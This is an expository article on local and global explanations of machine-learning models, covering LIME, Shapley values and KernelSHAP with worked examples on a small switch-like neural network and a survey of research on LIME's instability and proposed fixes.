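# Local and global explanations of neural networks with LIME and Shapley values

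## What do "local" and "global" mean when a model is explained?

Explainable artificial intelligence is research into ways of describing how a trained machine-learning model turns inputs into outputs. Researchers sort these explanations by scope. A local explanation accounts for the model's prediction for one input, while a global explanation describes the model over all its inputs. Two widely used methods are LIME, which fits a small, readable model around one input, and SHAP, which divides a prediction among the parts of the input using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory.

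A model here is a function that takes a list of numbers, called features, and returns a prediction. A bank's model might take an applicant's income, debts and years in work and return a probability of repayment. An image classifier takes thousands of pixel values and returns a score for "dog". A neural network is a model built from layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and passes the sum through a non-linear function. A large network has billions of weights, and reading them does not explain why one applicant scored 0.4 and another 0.7, even though anyone with access to the network can inspect them all.

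Many explanations are attributions, which are lists of numbers, one per feature, that measure how much each feature contributed to the output. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, write an attribution as a vector (R1, …, RN) for an input with N features and one chosen output of the network. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, define it as a function of both the model and the input, so the numbers can change when the input does.

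The gradient is the list of a model's slopes at an input, one per feature. If the slope for income is 3, raising income by 0.01 raises the output by about 0.03. A surrogate model is a simple model, often a linear formula, that an analyst fits to imitate the complex one and then interprets in its place. A local surrogate imitates the model near one input, while a global surrogate imitates it across all inputs.

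Whether someone needs a local or a global explanation depends on their role. Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021), in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, separate explanations of an output, such as the denial of a loan, from explanations of the process behind it, which includes the system's design and data. Their employer, the US standards institute NIST, illustrates the difference with a loan applicant who wants to know why she was refused and a software designer who wants to improve the system. The applicant is asking about a single decision. For some decisions of this kind, the EU AI Act's *Article 86* gives people a legal right to an explanation of "the main elements of the decision taken" if certain high-risk AI systems were involved and the decision affected them adversely. The leasing federation Leaseurope notes that AI used to evaluate a person's creditworthiness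 counts as high-risk. An auditor has to ask about the model instead, for instance whether it relies on a feature it should ignore, and for how many applicants.

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), the paper that introduced LIME, makes the same distinction between trusting a prediction and trusting a model. One of its examples shows how the two views can work together. A classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" reached 94% accuracy on held-out data. The local explanation of a single prediction exposed a fault by showing that the classifier gave weight to the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have no bearing on either subject. A count over the training data then showed how widespread the fault was, with "Posting" appearing in 22% of the examples, 99% of them from the atheism group.

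### Linear models and interactions

For one class of models the applicant and the auditor could work from the same sheet of paper. A linear model has the form

f(x) = b + w1·x1 + w2·x2 + … + wn·xn,

and its slope for feature j is the coefficient wj whatever the input. One list of n coefficients gives the sensitivity of every single prediction and describes the whole model as well.

One curve per feature can describe a model across all inputs if the model is additive, meaning that its output is a sum of separate functions of single features. The slope for income may be steep among low earners and flat among high earners, but a single curve can show both. This no longer works when two features interact, meaning that the effect of one depends on the value of the other. A simple example is the product f = x1·x2, whose slope is x2 for x1 and x1 for x2. *Neural Network Attributions* (2019) uses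 these derivatives to show how the values of other features bias a gradient-based attribution. Raising x1 increases the output when x2 is positive and lowers it when x2 is negative, so no curve for x1 alone can be right in both cases.

Interactions between features also limit what one number per feature can express about a single input. For example, if a model outputs the product of x1 and x2, and both equal 1, then removing either feature or both by setting them to zero lowers the output by 1. To match all of these changes, an attribution would have to give each feature 1 and still add up to 1, which is impossible. Ancona and colleagues prove more generally that, for five common attribution methods, the attributions match the effect of removing every possible set of features only where the model behaves linearly.

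### The switch model

A small model with one strong interaction will serve as the worked example from here on. It has three features, x1, x2 and a switch s:

- f = x1 if s = −1
- f = x2 if s = +1

The values of x1 and x2 are uniform on [−1, 1], s is equally likely to be −1 or +1, and all three are independent. The example is artificial, but a neural network with two hidden units computes it exactly. Write relu(z) for the function, common in such networks, that returns z when z is positive and zero otherwise. Then

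f = relu(x1 − s) + relu(x2 + s) − 1.

When s = −1, the unit that receives x1 returns x1 + 1 and the unit that receives x2 returns zero, which leaves x1. When s = +1, the first unit returns zero and the second returns x2 + 1, which leaves x2.

Two inputs, A and B, differ only in the switch:

| Input | x1 | x2 | s | Output | Slope for x1 | Slope for x2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.6 | −1 | 0.8 | 1 | 0 |
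| B | 0.8 | 0.6 | +1 | 0.6 | 0 | 1 |

At A, a small rise in x1 raises the output by the same amount, and a small rise in x2 has no effect. At B, the reverse is true. The table gives no slope for s because s takes only two values; flipping it moves the output from 0.8 to 0.6 at A and from 0.6 to 0.8 at B. The slopes (1, 0) are correct at A but both are wrong at B, so an explanation made of slopes has to change when the switch does. The model's two-line definition is a good global explanation, but it includes a condition that a list of one number per feature cannot express.

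### Coverage, size of change and uniqueness

Researchers use "local" and "global" in two senses. The more common sense is coverage, meaning how many inputs the explanation is about. Carrillo, Cantú and Noriega (2021), in *Individual Explanations in Machine Learning Models*, call a method local if it explains the prediction for one instance or a group of nearby instances, and global if it describes the behaviour of the whole model. Current definitions are much the same, for instance in Higgs, Jones and colleagues' *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026).

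Even a local explanation has to refer to more than one input. Lipton and Chai point out in the lecture slides *"Interpretable" Machine Learning* that a model only returns its output at a single exact input. At A, that output is 0.8. Anything further concerns the model's outputs at other inputs, and somebody has to choose those inputs and decide how to summarise the outputs.

"Local" and "global" can also refer to the size of the change that an explanation considers. A gradient describes the effect of tiny changes around the input. An analyst may instead want to account for the whole distance between the input and a baseline, a reference input such as all zeros or the average of the data. The simplest way to estimate this is to multiply each feature's gradient by its distance from the baseline. Ancona and colleagues call the gradient a local attribution and the product a global one. They illustrate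 both with a linear model of two investments, in which the capital after ten years is 1.05·x1 + 10·x2. An investor deciding where to put the next dollar should compare the coefficients, 1.05 and 10, and choose x2. But if the investor had put $100,000 into x1 and $1,000 into x2, then x1 contributed $105,000 of the final $115,000 and x2 only $10,000. With a baseline of zero, the global attribution therefore ranks x1 above x2, the reverse of the local ranking, even though the model is linear and its coefficients are the same for every input.

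Those dollar contributions are "global" in the sense of size but local in coverage, since they belong to one portfolio. Yeh and colleagues use the term the same way and warn that it is used differently elsewhere. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) separates the two senses most clearly, by treating the size of the perturbation as "an independent axis of variation" among methods that all explain a single input. One of its examples, a technique by Zintgraf and colleagues, explains one image by replacing patches of it with plausible filler, which is a large change to a single input.

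In the switch model, with the switch held fixed and zero as the baseline for x1 and x2, the slopes (1, 0) at A become contributions of (0.8, 0), and the slopes (0, 1) at B become (0, 0.6). Each pair adds up to the output because the model is linear on either side of the switch. When a function isn't linear between the baseline and the input, slope times distance from the baseline is only an estimate, and it can fail badly where the function levels off. For example, a function might return x up to 1 and stay at 1 for all larger x. At x = 3 its slope is zero, so slope times distance is also zero, although moving x from 0 to 3 raised the output by 1.

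Higgs and colleagues measured how far gradients and contributions diverge in a trained network. The network forecasts the Lorenz-63 system, a three-variable model of chaotic motion, with near-perfect accuracy (an R² of 0.9999). Over 500 sampled states, they compared gradients with the contributions given by methods of the gradient-times-input type, and found correlations between −0.08 and 0.02. When they compared only magnitudes, the correlation rose to at most 0.35. The gap arises partly because two of the three variables are negative about as often as they are positive, so multiplying by them reverses many signs. The system is also very small. Still, the disagreement is not evidence against either family of methods, because gradients and contributions measure different things, and each family correlated with a reference that the researchers had derived for it from the governing equations.

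Whether a method is local or global does not determine whether its explanations are unique, meaning that the same model and input always give the same explanation. A gradient is as local as an explanation can be, and wherever it exists there is only one. LIME is also local, but it relies on randomly altered copies of the input, and *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026) cautions that small changes in the sampling can produce different explanations for the same patient. Permutation importance is global, and its results vary too. It measures how much the model's accuracy drops when one feature's values are randomly shuffled across the whole dataset, and a different shuffle gives a somewhat different figure.

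### The common account of LIME and Shapley values

The distinctions above show where a familiar summary of the two methods, that LIME is local while Shapley values are global and fixed, needs correcting. *An Explainable Regression Framework for Predicting Remaining Useful Life of Machines* (2022) makes a milder version of the claim, that SHAP, "in contrast to LIME", provides both local and global explanations.

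SHAP is as local as LIME in coverage. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), which introduced SHAP, places it among "local methods designed to explain a prediction" from a single input, and Carrillo and colleagues list both methods as local. Analysts combine many SHAP attributions to describe the whole model, and Ribeiro and colleagues proposed presenting a selection of LIME explanations for the same purpose, so this use does not distinguish SHAP from LIME.

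The word "global" fits SHAP better when it refers to the size of the change. A French survey of methods for insurers, *Interprétabilité des modèles* (2020), describes both methods as local but distinguishes them by their point of comparison. SHAP explains the gap between a prediction and the model's average prediction over the data, while LIME explains the gap between a prediction and a local average. This difference may well be why SHAP came to be called global.

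Once the input, the reference data and the treatment of a missing feature are settled, the Shapley rule allows only one set of values, but those values generally change with the input. This holds even for a linear model. If its features are independent, Lundberg and Lee give the Shapley value of feature j as its coefficient multiplied by the difference xj minus its average. With a coefficient of 2 and an average of 3, a feature value of 5 receives +4 and a feature value of 1 receives −4.

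## Why does LIME fit a new model around every input?

LIME stands for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. "Model-agnostic" means that the method needs only the model's outputs, not its weights. Ribeiro and colleagues want an explanation to be readable, which rules out a list of several hundred weights, and to match what the model does. For a complex model, these requirements conflict. A surrogate that matched the model on every input would also match it near any single one, but they consider finding a readable surrogate of this kind an open challenge. LIME instead fits a short linear formula that only has to be accurate near the input being explained, so it fits a new one for each input.

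A formula fitted around one input may be useless elsewhere, just as the slopes at A are wrong at B in the switch model, so LIME fits a new one for the next input. Ribeiro and colleagues warn that local fidelity does not imply global fidelity, and that features that matter across the whole model may not matter near a particular input, and vice versa.

"Why Should I Trust You?: Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier" describes a test of whether local fits find the right features, using models simple enough to inspect. The test used logistic regressions and decision trees trained on reviews of books and DVDs. Each model used at most ten words for any one prediction, and the test measured the share of those words that each explanation recovered. LIME recovered more than 90% on average for both kinds of model. A competing method first approximated the whole classifier with one smooth function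 and then took that function's gradient at each review. Its recall was low, probably because a classifier with so many features is hard to approximate everywhere at once. The result supports the case for working locally, although a model that uses ten words is much easier to explain than a large network.

### The algorithm

LIME first describes the input x as a list x′ of ones, one for each part that a person could recognise. The parts are words in a text, or patches of similar neighbouring pixels in an image. They are the features of the explanation, even if the classifier works on something less readable, such as numerical codes for words. For tables of numbers, the standard software divides each column into four bins that hold equal shares of the data, and the column's entry in the list records whether a value lies in the same bin as the original. The explanation then refers to "income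 between 30,000 and 45,000" rather than just to income.

LIME next makes random copies of the list in which some ones have become zeros. Each altered list z′ corresponds to an actual input z, which the software builds by deleting words, greying out patches or drawing a value at random from one of the bins. It runs the model on every copy and records the output f(z). It also gives each copy a weight according to its distance D from the original:

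π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

This formula is the kernel, and σ is the kernel width. An unaltered copy has weight 1, a copy at distance σ has weight 0.37, and a copy at distance 2σ has weight 0.02. Only the closest copies influence the result when σ is small, and all copies count about equally when σ is very large.

The explanation is the surrogate g that minimises

L(f, g, π) + Ω(g), where L = Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))².

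The sum L measures how far the surrogate's predictions are from the model's on the sampled copies, weighting nearby copies most heavily. The term Ω penalizes complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues restrict g to linear formulas and set Ω to zero if the formula uses at most K features and to infinity otherwise, so no explanation can use more than K features.

Finding the best K features exactly would take too long, so LIME approximates. It first runs Lasso, a form of regression that penalises the sum of the absolute weights and so sets many of them to zero, and keeps K of the features with nonzero weights. It then fits the weights of those K features by weighted least squares, without the penalty. In 2016, LIME took under three seconds on a laptop to explain one prediction of a random forest with 1,000 trees, using 5,000 altered copies of the input. Explaining one prediction of Google's Inception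 image network took about ten minutes.

This procedure cannot explain some kinds of behaviour, however many copies it uses. If a model labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro", hiding patches will not reveal the reason, because the colour is in every patch. A model may also be strongly non-linear even close to the input, in which case no linear formula fits well. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest measuring the error of the fit on the sampled copies and showing it to the user with the explanation.

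### LIME at input A

The switch model has three features, so there are only eight ways to mask them, and LIME can use all eight without sampling. Input A has x1 = 0.8, x2 = 0.6 and s = −1. We mask features by averaging the model's output over their values in the data. If only x1 is known, the switch selects x1 half of the time, giving 0.8, and x2 the other half, giving 0 on average, so the output for this mask is 0.4.

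The table lists all eight outputs and the predictions of two linear surrogates, one fitted with a very narrow kernel and the other with equal weights on all eight masks. Both surrogates include a constant term, which the original paper's formula omits but the standard software for tabular data includes.

| Known features | Model's output | Narrow-kernel surrogate | Equal-weight surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
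| none | 0 | −0.1 | −0.025 |
| x1 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.575 |
| x2 | 0.3 | −0.1 | 0.125 |
| s | 0 | 0 | 0.025 |
| x1, x2 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.725 |
| x1, s | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.625 |
| x2, s | 0 | 0 | 0.175 |
| all | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.775 |

Under the narrow kernel, only the full input and the three copies with a single masked feature affect the fit. Each feature's weight is then the drop in output when that feature alone is masked. Masking x1 lowers the output from 0.8 to 0, masking x2 changes nothing, and masking s lowers it to 0.7, so the weights for (x1, x2, s) are (0.8, 0, 0.1). Under equal weighting, each feature's weight is its average effect over the four combinations of the other two features, which gives (0.6, 0.15, 0.05).

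Both answers are computed correctly. The narrow surrogate is exact on the four masks nearest to A but is off by as much as 0.4 on masks further away. The equal-weight surrogate is never off by more than 0.175, but it is not exact on any mask. They disagree about x2 because x2 has no effect when the switch is known to be −1 but has an effect when the switch is masked.

For widths in between, a result from Tan, Tian and Li (2023), in *GLIME*, gives a short formula. Suppose that D² is the number of masked features and that LIME draws all masks with equal probability. Weighting the masks by the kernel is then equivalent to drawing masks that keep each feature with probability q = 1/(1 + exp(−1/σ²)) and weighting them equally. At A, the LIME weights come to

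- x1: 0.4 + 0.4q
- x2: 0.3 − 0.3q
- s: 0.1q

As the kernel narrows from infinitely wide to infinitely narrow, q rises from 0.5 to 1. The weights of x2 and s are equal at q = 0.75, where σ is about 0.95. For the same model, input and masking, a user who asks for the two most important features will get x1 and s below that width, and x1 and x2 above it. The regression form of SHAP can use the same eight outputs, but its kernel has no width to choose.

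Even the narrowest kernel does not reproduce the gradient. The slope for x1 at A is 1, but its LIME weight is 0.8 because masking x1 changes it from 0.8 to its average of 0. In this version of LIME, "near" means that few features are masked, however much their values change. At B, the narrow kernel gives (0, 0.6, −0.1), so the large weight is now on the second feature instead of the first, and the switch's weight is negative.

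### What the weights estimate

If LIME is sound, it should at least give sensible weights for a linear model, where the right answer is known. *Explaining the Explainer* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) proves this for a simplified version of LIME for tables. With enough samples, each feature's weight is proportional to the model's slope for that feature, so features the model doesn't use get a weight of zero.

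However, the constant of proportionality can differ between features. In one experiment, the model was 10·x1 − 10·x2, with eight other features that it did not use. The two slopes have the same size, but at a kernel width of 1 the LIME weights were about 11.4 and −4.1. At a width of 0.53, the weight of x2 vanished while x1 kept a non-zero weight, so a user would have concluded that the model did not use x2.

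The bins cause this. In this setting, a LIME weight is the slope multiplied by the difference between the feature's kernel-weighted average inside the input's bin and its average outside. Narrowing the kernel moves the centre of the weighted samples from the data mean towards the input. If that centre is at the bin's midpoint for some kernel width, the two averages are equal and the weight is zero, whatever the slope.

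That analysis measured distance between the actual values, whereas the standard software counts how many features have moved to another bin. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) analyses the standard version and finds instead that when LIME explains a linear model, its weights depend on the number of bins but not on the kernel width. In one example, the model had ten features, the data were spread evenly between −10 and 10, and the input was near the centre. Moving from four bins to five brought all ten weights close to zero, because the input now fell in the middle bin, whose average matched that of the others.

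For non-linear models, the kernel width matters in the standard software too. For a model trained on wine measurements, LIME's weight for one feature changed sign as the width varied, so the feature appeared to raise the prediction at some widths and lower it at others. Garreau and von Luxburg recommend wide kernels, partly to avoid this instability. But a wide kernel gives up some of the locality that motivated LIME and brings its result close to the equal-weight fit. At A, that fit gives x2 a weight of 0.15, although masking x2 alone changes nothing.

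Because of the bins, the standard software also does not quite fit a new model around every input. Two inputs that share a bin on every feature get the same explanation, apart from sampling noise. The network's output usually varies among such inputs, so one surrogate cannot match it at all of them. Two very similar inputs on opposite sides of a bin boundary can also get quite different explanations.

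LIME needs no bins for images, and the theory is simpler. *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021) shows that, if the model is linear and masked patches turn black, the weight of a patch is the sum over its pixels of coefficient times pixel value. Again, the weight doesn't depend on the kernel width. It measures the patch's contribution, as gradient-times-input does, rather than a slope, so a patch that is already black gets zero weight even if the model is very sensitive to it.

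For a linear model, LIME recovers the model's coefficients up to a scale that depends on the bins. For a non-linear model, more samples bring LIME closer to the best fit for the chosen masks and kernel. Different masks or a different kernel would give a different best fit, and there is no "true" local weight independent of these choices.

### Variation between runs

Real inputs have too many parts for LIME to try every mask. An image with 20 patches has about a million masks, and a run samples a few thousand of them. Ribeiro and colleagues described the method as fairly robust to sampling noise because the kernel gives less weight to masked copies far from the original input. Later measurements contradict this, and the kernel itself causes much of the sensitivity to noise.

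Tan and colleagues explained one image twice, with different random seeds and 16,384 copies each time. The two explanations scored below 0.4 on a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical). A typical copy of an image with 20 patches has about half of them masked, and at the default width for images, 0.25, its weight is around 10 to the power −70. Even a copy with one masked patch has a weight of only about one ten-millionth. Only about 2 in 100,000 copies have at most one masked patch, so a run of 16,384 would contain fewer than one on average.

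LIME's final regression includes a small penalty on large weights (ridge regression), which keeps the calculation numerically stable. This penalty normally hardly matters, but when the copies have almost no weight, it dominates and pushes the explanation towards zero. What remains depends on which copies the run happened to draw. Garreau and von Luxburg's wine experiment also shows weights shrinking to zero at very small widths. The exact weights at A approach (0.8, 0, 0.1), so the shrinkage comes from the penalty and the limited sample.

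In *MASALA* (2024), Anwar, Griffiths and colleagues measured the variation at four kernel widths. One of their two models predicted how much longer aircraft engines would last, and the other, a recurrent neural network, predicted the air temperature at Heathrow. They explained each of 20 randomly chosen test inputs ten times. Their consistency score is 1 minus the average standard deviation of the normalised weights, so identical explanations score 1. The error is the gap between the surrogate's and the model's outputs at the explained input. The table gives averages over five runs of the experiment.

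| LIME kernel width | Consistency, engines | Consistency, temperature | Error, engines | Error, temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.84 | 0.54 | 70.8 | 0.00 |
| 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.56 | 70.8 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.63 | 0.84 | 70.8 | 1.16 |
| 1.0 | 0.73 | 0.94 | 67.0 | 4.66 |

The temperature results show a trade-off between accuracy and consistency. At a width of 0.1, the surrogate reproduces the network's output almost perfectly, but its weights change a good deal from run to run. At a width of 1, the weights are nearly repeatable, but the surrogate misses the network's output by 4.66 degrees on average, more than the network's own typical error of about 3 degrees against the actual weather. The engine results don't show this trade-off, since consistency is highest at the narrowest width and the error is large at all four widths, so a width that works for one model is a poor guide to another.

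The variation also depends on the input. *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework with Automated LLM-Based Natural Language Explanation Generation* (2026) repeated each LIME explanation ten times for models of energy systems. Explanations of a fault detector barely changed. For a neural network that predicted energy use, they varied more when the input was close to a boundary between building types, where a linear surrogate fits worst.

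### Attempts to repair LIME

One remedy, proposed by Tan and colleagues, is to draw masks directly with the keep-probability q. This converges to the same limit as LIME with far fewer samples, because no copy has a negligible weight. It does not fix a badly chosen width. At σ = 0.25, q is about 0.9999999, and only about two in a million copies of a 20-patch image would have anything masked. A ridge regression without a constant term, fitted only to intact copies, gives every patch the same weight each time, so the result is repeatable but uninformative. Tan and colleagues' framework also allows other sampling schemes, including small random changes around the input that need no grey or black filler.

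Anwar and colleagues proposed another approach, MASALA, which chooses a neighbourhood for each input. It plots the model's predictions against each feature and divides every plot into stretches that look roughly linear. The neighbourhood consists of the data points that fall in the same stretch as the input on every feature, and the surrogate is an ordinary linear regression on those points. MASALA's average error was 35.9 on the engine model, about half of LIME's, and 0.50 on the temperature model, where LIME did better at its two narrowest widths. Its consistency was a perfect 1.00 on both models, which its design guarantees because it involves no random sampling. Looking at one feature at a time can hide an interaction between features. In the switch model, predictions plotted against x1 have an average slope of one half throughout, and the plot doesn't separate the two positions of the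 switch.

In *AutoLIME and PWA-LIME* (2025), Porcari, Breschi and Formentin keep LIME's kernel but tune its width separately for each input. They search for the width that gives the smallest typical error, refitting the surrogate at each width they try and using an error measure that limits the influence of a few very large misses. They describe their results as preliminary, and they tested only a small neural network trained to predict the motion of a simulated disk with an off-centre weight.

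A better neighbourhood does not help if the model is nonlinear within it, so several recent methods replace LIME's linear surrogate with a nonlinear one. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (Shrestha, Dubey and Liu, 2026) uses a surrogate made of straight pieces joined at bends, and draws the perturbed copies of the input from a ball around it. The paper compares this method with LIME and with LEMON, an earlier method that also samples from a ball but keeps a linear surrogate. The comparison covers five tabular datasets, three types of classifier and six kernel widths, with 50,000 fresh samples to measure the error around each input.

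On average, the new method's error was 64.8% lower than LIME's and 32% lower than LEMON's. LEMON's error was already 47% lower than LIME's, which suggests that most of the improvement came from the sampling and a smaller part from the bends. The fresh samples came from the same kind of ball that LEMON and the new method use for fitting, which favours those two over LIME. The bent surrogate was not always the most accurate. For a neural network trained on breast cancer data, at LIME's default width, the errors were 0.985 for LIME, 0.228 for LEMON and 0.287 for the new method. An error close to 1 is very poor for a model whose outputs are probabilities. Shrestha and colleagues also argue that this default width, which grows with the number of features, is too large to count as local. They report better "stability", meaning that the error varies less from one input to another, but they did not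 measure whether repeated runs agree.

The shape of the surrogate determines which kinds of non-linearity it can express. *Sparse and Faithful Local Explanations with Piecewise Linear Surrogates* introduces PL-LIME, which gives each feature its own bent line anchored at the input. These lines can show that a feature's effect levels off, but their sum is still an additive model, so it cannot represent that x1 matters only when the switch is −1. A decision tree can, because it can branch on the switch first. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026), in *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, use trees with softened branches as surrogates and report better fidelity than the usual LIME surrogates on several tabular datasets, though their method takes more computation. The explanation is then a set of rules or a summary of them, which is more for the reader to take in than K numbers.

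LIME's objective does not force the surrogate to agree with the model at the explained input. At A, for example, the equal-weight surrogate returns 0.775, while the model returns 0.8. Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026), in *Probabilistic Linear Explanations*, found that LIME systematically missed the model's output at the explained input across classification and regression tasks. To repair this, they require agreement at that input and then look for the best linear formula with at most k features.

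This strict condition is close to the one Lundberg and Lee impose on SHAP and call "local accuracy". A surrogate that must pass through one point has less freedom to fit the others, and LIME sometimes had the lower average error over the neighbourhood. Koriche and colleagues judge explanations mainly by a different measure. They take the altered inputs that the formula gives the same value as the original, and measure how far the model's outputs on those inputs differ from its output on the original. Their method did better than LIME on this measure at every setting they tried, but they also designed the method to improve this measure.

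## In what sense is a Shapley attribution fixed?

Unlike LIME, the Shapley value has no kernel width for the user to choose. Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953 as a rule for dividing a team's earnings among its members. When the rule is used to explain a prediction, the features replace the members and the model's output replaces the earnings. *shapr* (2025), a paper on the software package of the same name, credits Štrumbelj and Kononenko with first using the rule this way in 2010, seven years before SHAP.

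What a member adds to a team usually depends on who is already there. Shapley's solution was to average over every order in which the members could arrive. For a prediction, the calculation starts with all features masked and reveals them one at a time, and each feature gets credit for the change in output at its arrival. Its Shapley value is the average of these changes over all orders. Three features can arrive in six orders, and the eight masked outputs at A supply all the numbers:

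| Order of arrival | Change from x1 | Change from x2 | Change from s |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1, x2, s | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| x1, s, x2 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| x2, x1, s | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| x2, s, x1 | 0.8 | 0.3 | −0.3 |
| s, x1, x2 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| s, x2, x1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 0.6 | 0.15 | 0.05 |

In the fourth row, for example, x2 raises the output from 0 to 0.3. The switch then returns the output to 0, because x2 has no effect when s = −1. Finally, x1 raises the output to 0.8. Every row adds up to 0.8, which is the prediction minus the average output of 0, so the averages also add up to 0.8.

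With many features, it is quicker to group the orders by which features come before the one of interest. Write v(S) for the value function, which gives the model's output when only the features in the set S are known. For a model with M features, the Shapley value of feature i is

φi = Σ [ |S|! · (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] · [ v(S with i) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over all sets S that leave out i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S arrive before i. For x1 at A, the formula gives 1/3 · 0.4 for arriving first, 1/6 · 0.4 for arriving after x2 only, 1/6 · 0.8 for arriving after s only and 1/3 · 0.8 for arriving last, which adds up to 0.6.

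Input B has the same x1 and x2 as A but the opposite switch, so its masked outputs match A's while the switch is unknown. Once s = +1 is known, the output is 0 if x1 is the only other known input and 0.6 whenever x2 is known. The Shapley values at B are (0.2, 0.45, −0.05), which sum to 0.6. Flipping the switch changes all three values and moves most of the credit from x1 to x2, so neither list is the Shapley attribution of the model as a whole. The formula is the same at both inputs and gives one attribution for each value function.

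### The properties that single out the rule

There are many other ways to average a feature's contributions. The argument for Shapley's is that it alone has certain desirable properties. Lundberg and Lee consider explanations of the form LIME uses, a constant φ0 plus one number for each known feature, and ask for three properties in their 2017 paper:

- Local accuracy: the constant and the attributions add up to the model's output at the explained input.
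- Missingness: a feature that is already absent from the explained input gets zero.
- Consistency: if a feature contributes at least as much in one model as in another, whichever other features are known, its attribution in the first model is at least as high.

The theorem states that only the Shapley values have local accuracy, missingness and consistency. LIME can fail local accuracy, as the equal-weight surrogate does at A. Missingness makes no difference at A because all three features are present.

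The theorem needs symmetry as an additional requirement. Symmetry means that two features get equal credit if they make the same contribution to every set of other features. The economist Peyton Young proved in 1985 that the Shapley values are the only ones that satisfy local accuracy, a version of consistency, and symmetry. Lundberg and Lee (2016) listed symmetry as a requirement in *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions*, but they dropped it a year later, arguing that consistency implied it. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) gives a counterexample to this claim, built on one fixed ordering of the features.

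Without symmetry, a rule could always reveal x1 before x2 and credit each feature with the change it makes. The credits would always add up to the output, and a feature that contributes more in every situation would never get less. But for the product x1·x2 at (1, 1), with masked features set to zero, this rule gives x1 no credit and x2 the whole output of 1, although the two features play identical roles. Requiring symmetry excludes this rule and restores the uniqueness result.

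Shapley's own proof, which Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, summarise, started from slightly different properties and shows more clearly where the numbers come from. It splits the value function into pieces. Each piece belongs to a set of features and counts only when all of them are known. At A, there are four:

- 0.4 for x1 alone
- 0.3 for x2 alone
- 0.4 for x1 and s together, because knowing that s = −1 doubles the effect of x1
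- −0.3 for x2 and s together, because knowing that s = −1 cancels the effect of x2

Features outside a piece add nothing to it and get no share of it. Those inside are interchangeable, so symmetry gives them equal shares. Adding up the shares gives 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6 for x1, 0.3 − 0.15 = 0.15 for x2 and 0.2 − 0.15 = 0.05 for the switch.

The main effect of the axioms is to require the equal split, which is a convention about fairness. Nothing in the switch model indicates that half of the joint 0.4 belongs to x1 and half to the switch. The final values also don't show the separate effects that were added to produce them. The switch's small value of 0.05 is the sum of two larger effects, +0.2 and −0.15.

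### SHAP as a regression refitted at each input

The Shapley values can also come out of LIME's own procedure. Lundberg and Lee showed that a weighted linear regression on masked copies of the input returns them exactly, provided that the regression has no complexity penalty and uses a particular kernel. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (2026) traces the underlying theorem to work by Charnes and colleagues in 1988, long before anyone applied it to machine learning. For a mask that leaves k of the M features known, the weight is

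π(k) = (M − 1) / (C(M, k) · k · (M − k)),

where C(M, k) is the number of ways to choose k features out of M. This is the Shapley kernel, and the method based on it is called KernelSHAP. The formula divides by zero when no features are known and when all of them are. The weight of those two masks is infinite, which means that the surrogate has to match the model on both of them exactly:

- φ0 = v(no features), the model's average output over the reference data
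- φ0 + φ1 + … + φM = f(x), the prediction itself

With three features, the kernel gives each of the other six masks a weight of 1/3. The regression at A therefore finds the three numbers that add up to 0.8 and have the smallest total squared error on those six masks, which are (0.6, 0.15, 0.05). At B, the masked outputs are different and the numbers must add up to 0.6, so a new regression gives (0.2, 0.45, −0.05). SHAP can be computed just as LIME is, by fitting a new linear surrogate around every input, so it is misleading to say that only LIME refits.

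Requiring a surrogate to match the model exactly at both ends can increase its error in between. At A, the SHAP surrogate has the same slopes as the equal-weight LIME surrogate but a constant of 0 instead of −0.025. It matches the prediction exactly, but its largest error on the remaining masks is 0.2, compared with 0.175 for LIME.

The two methods also weight masks differently. LIME's kernel gives more weight to copies with few masked features, whereas the Shapley kernel is symmetric and gives a copy with one unmasked feature the same weight as a copy with one masked feature. With ten features, each of those copies has a weight of 0.1, while a copy with five unmasked features has a weight of about 0.0014. Half of SHAP's most heavily weighted copies are therefore nearly as far from the input as masking allows. This weighting suits SHAP, which has to account for the whole difference between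 the average output and the prediction, but it is not "local" in LIME's intended sense.

### How much the kernel matters

Different kernels turn the same regression into different, well-known attribution rules. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) works out several of them:

| Masks that count in the fit | What each feature's weight measures | Weights at A for (x1, x2, s) |
|---|---|---|
| All features known, or all but one | Change when the feature is removed from the full input | (0.8, 0, 0.1) |
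| No features known, or just one | Change when the feature is added to nothing | (0.4, 0.3, 0) |
| All masks equally | Average change over all sets of other features | (0.6, 0.15, 0.05) |
| Shapley kernel | Average change over all orders | (0.6, 0.15, 0.05) |

The equal-weight rule in the third row is called the Banzhaf value, after an index of voting power. *Kernel Banzhaf* (2024) also obtains Banzhaf values from a linear regression over all masks, and uses that regression to estimate them from a small sample of masks.

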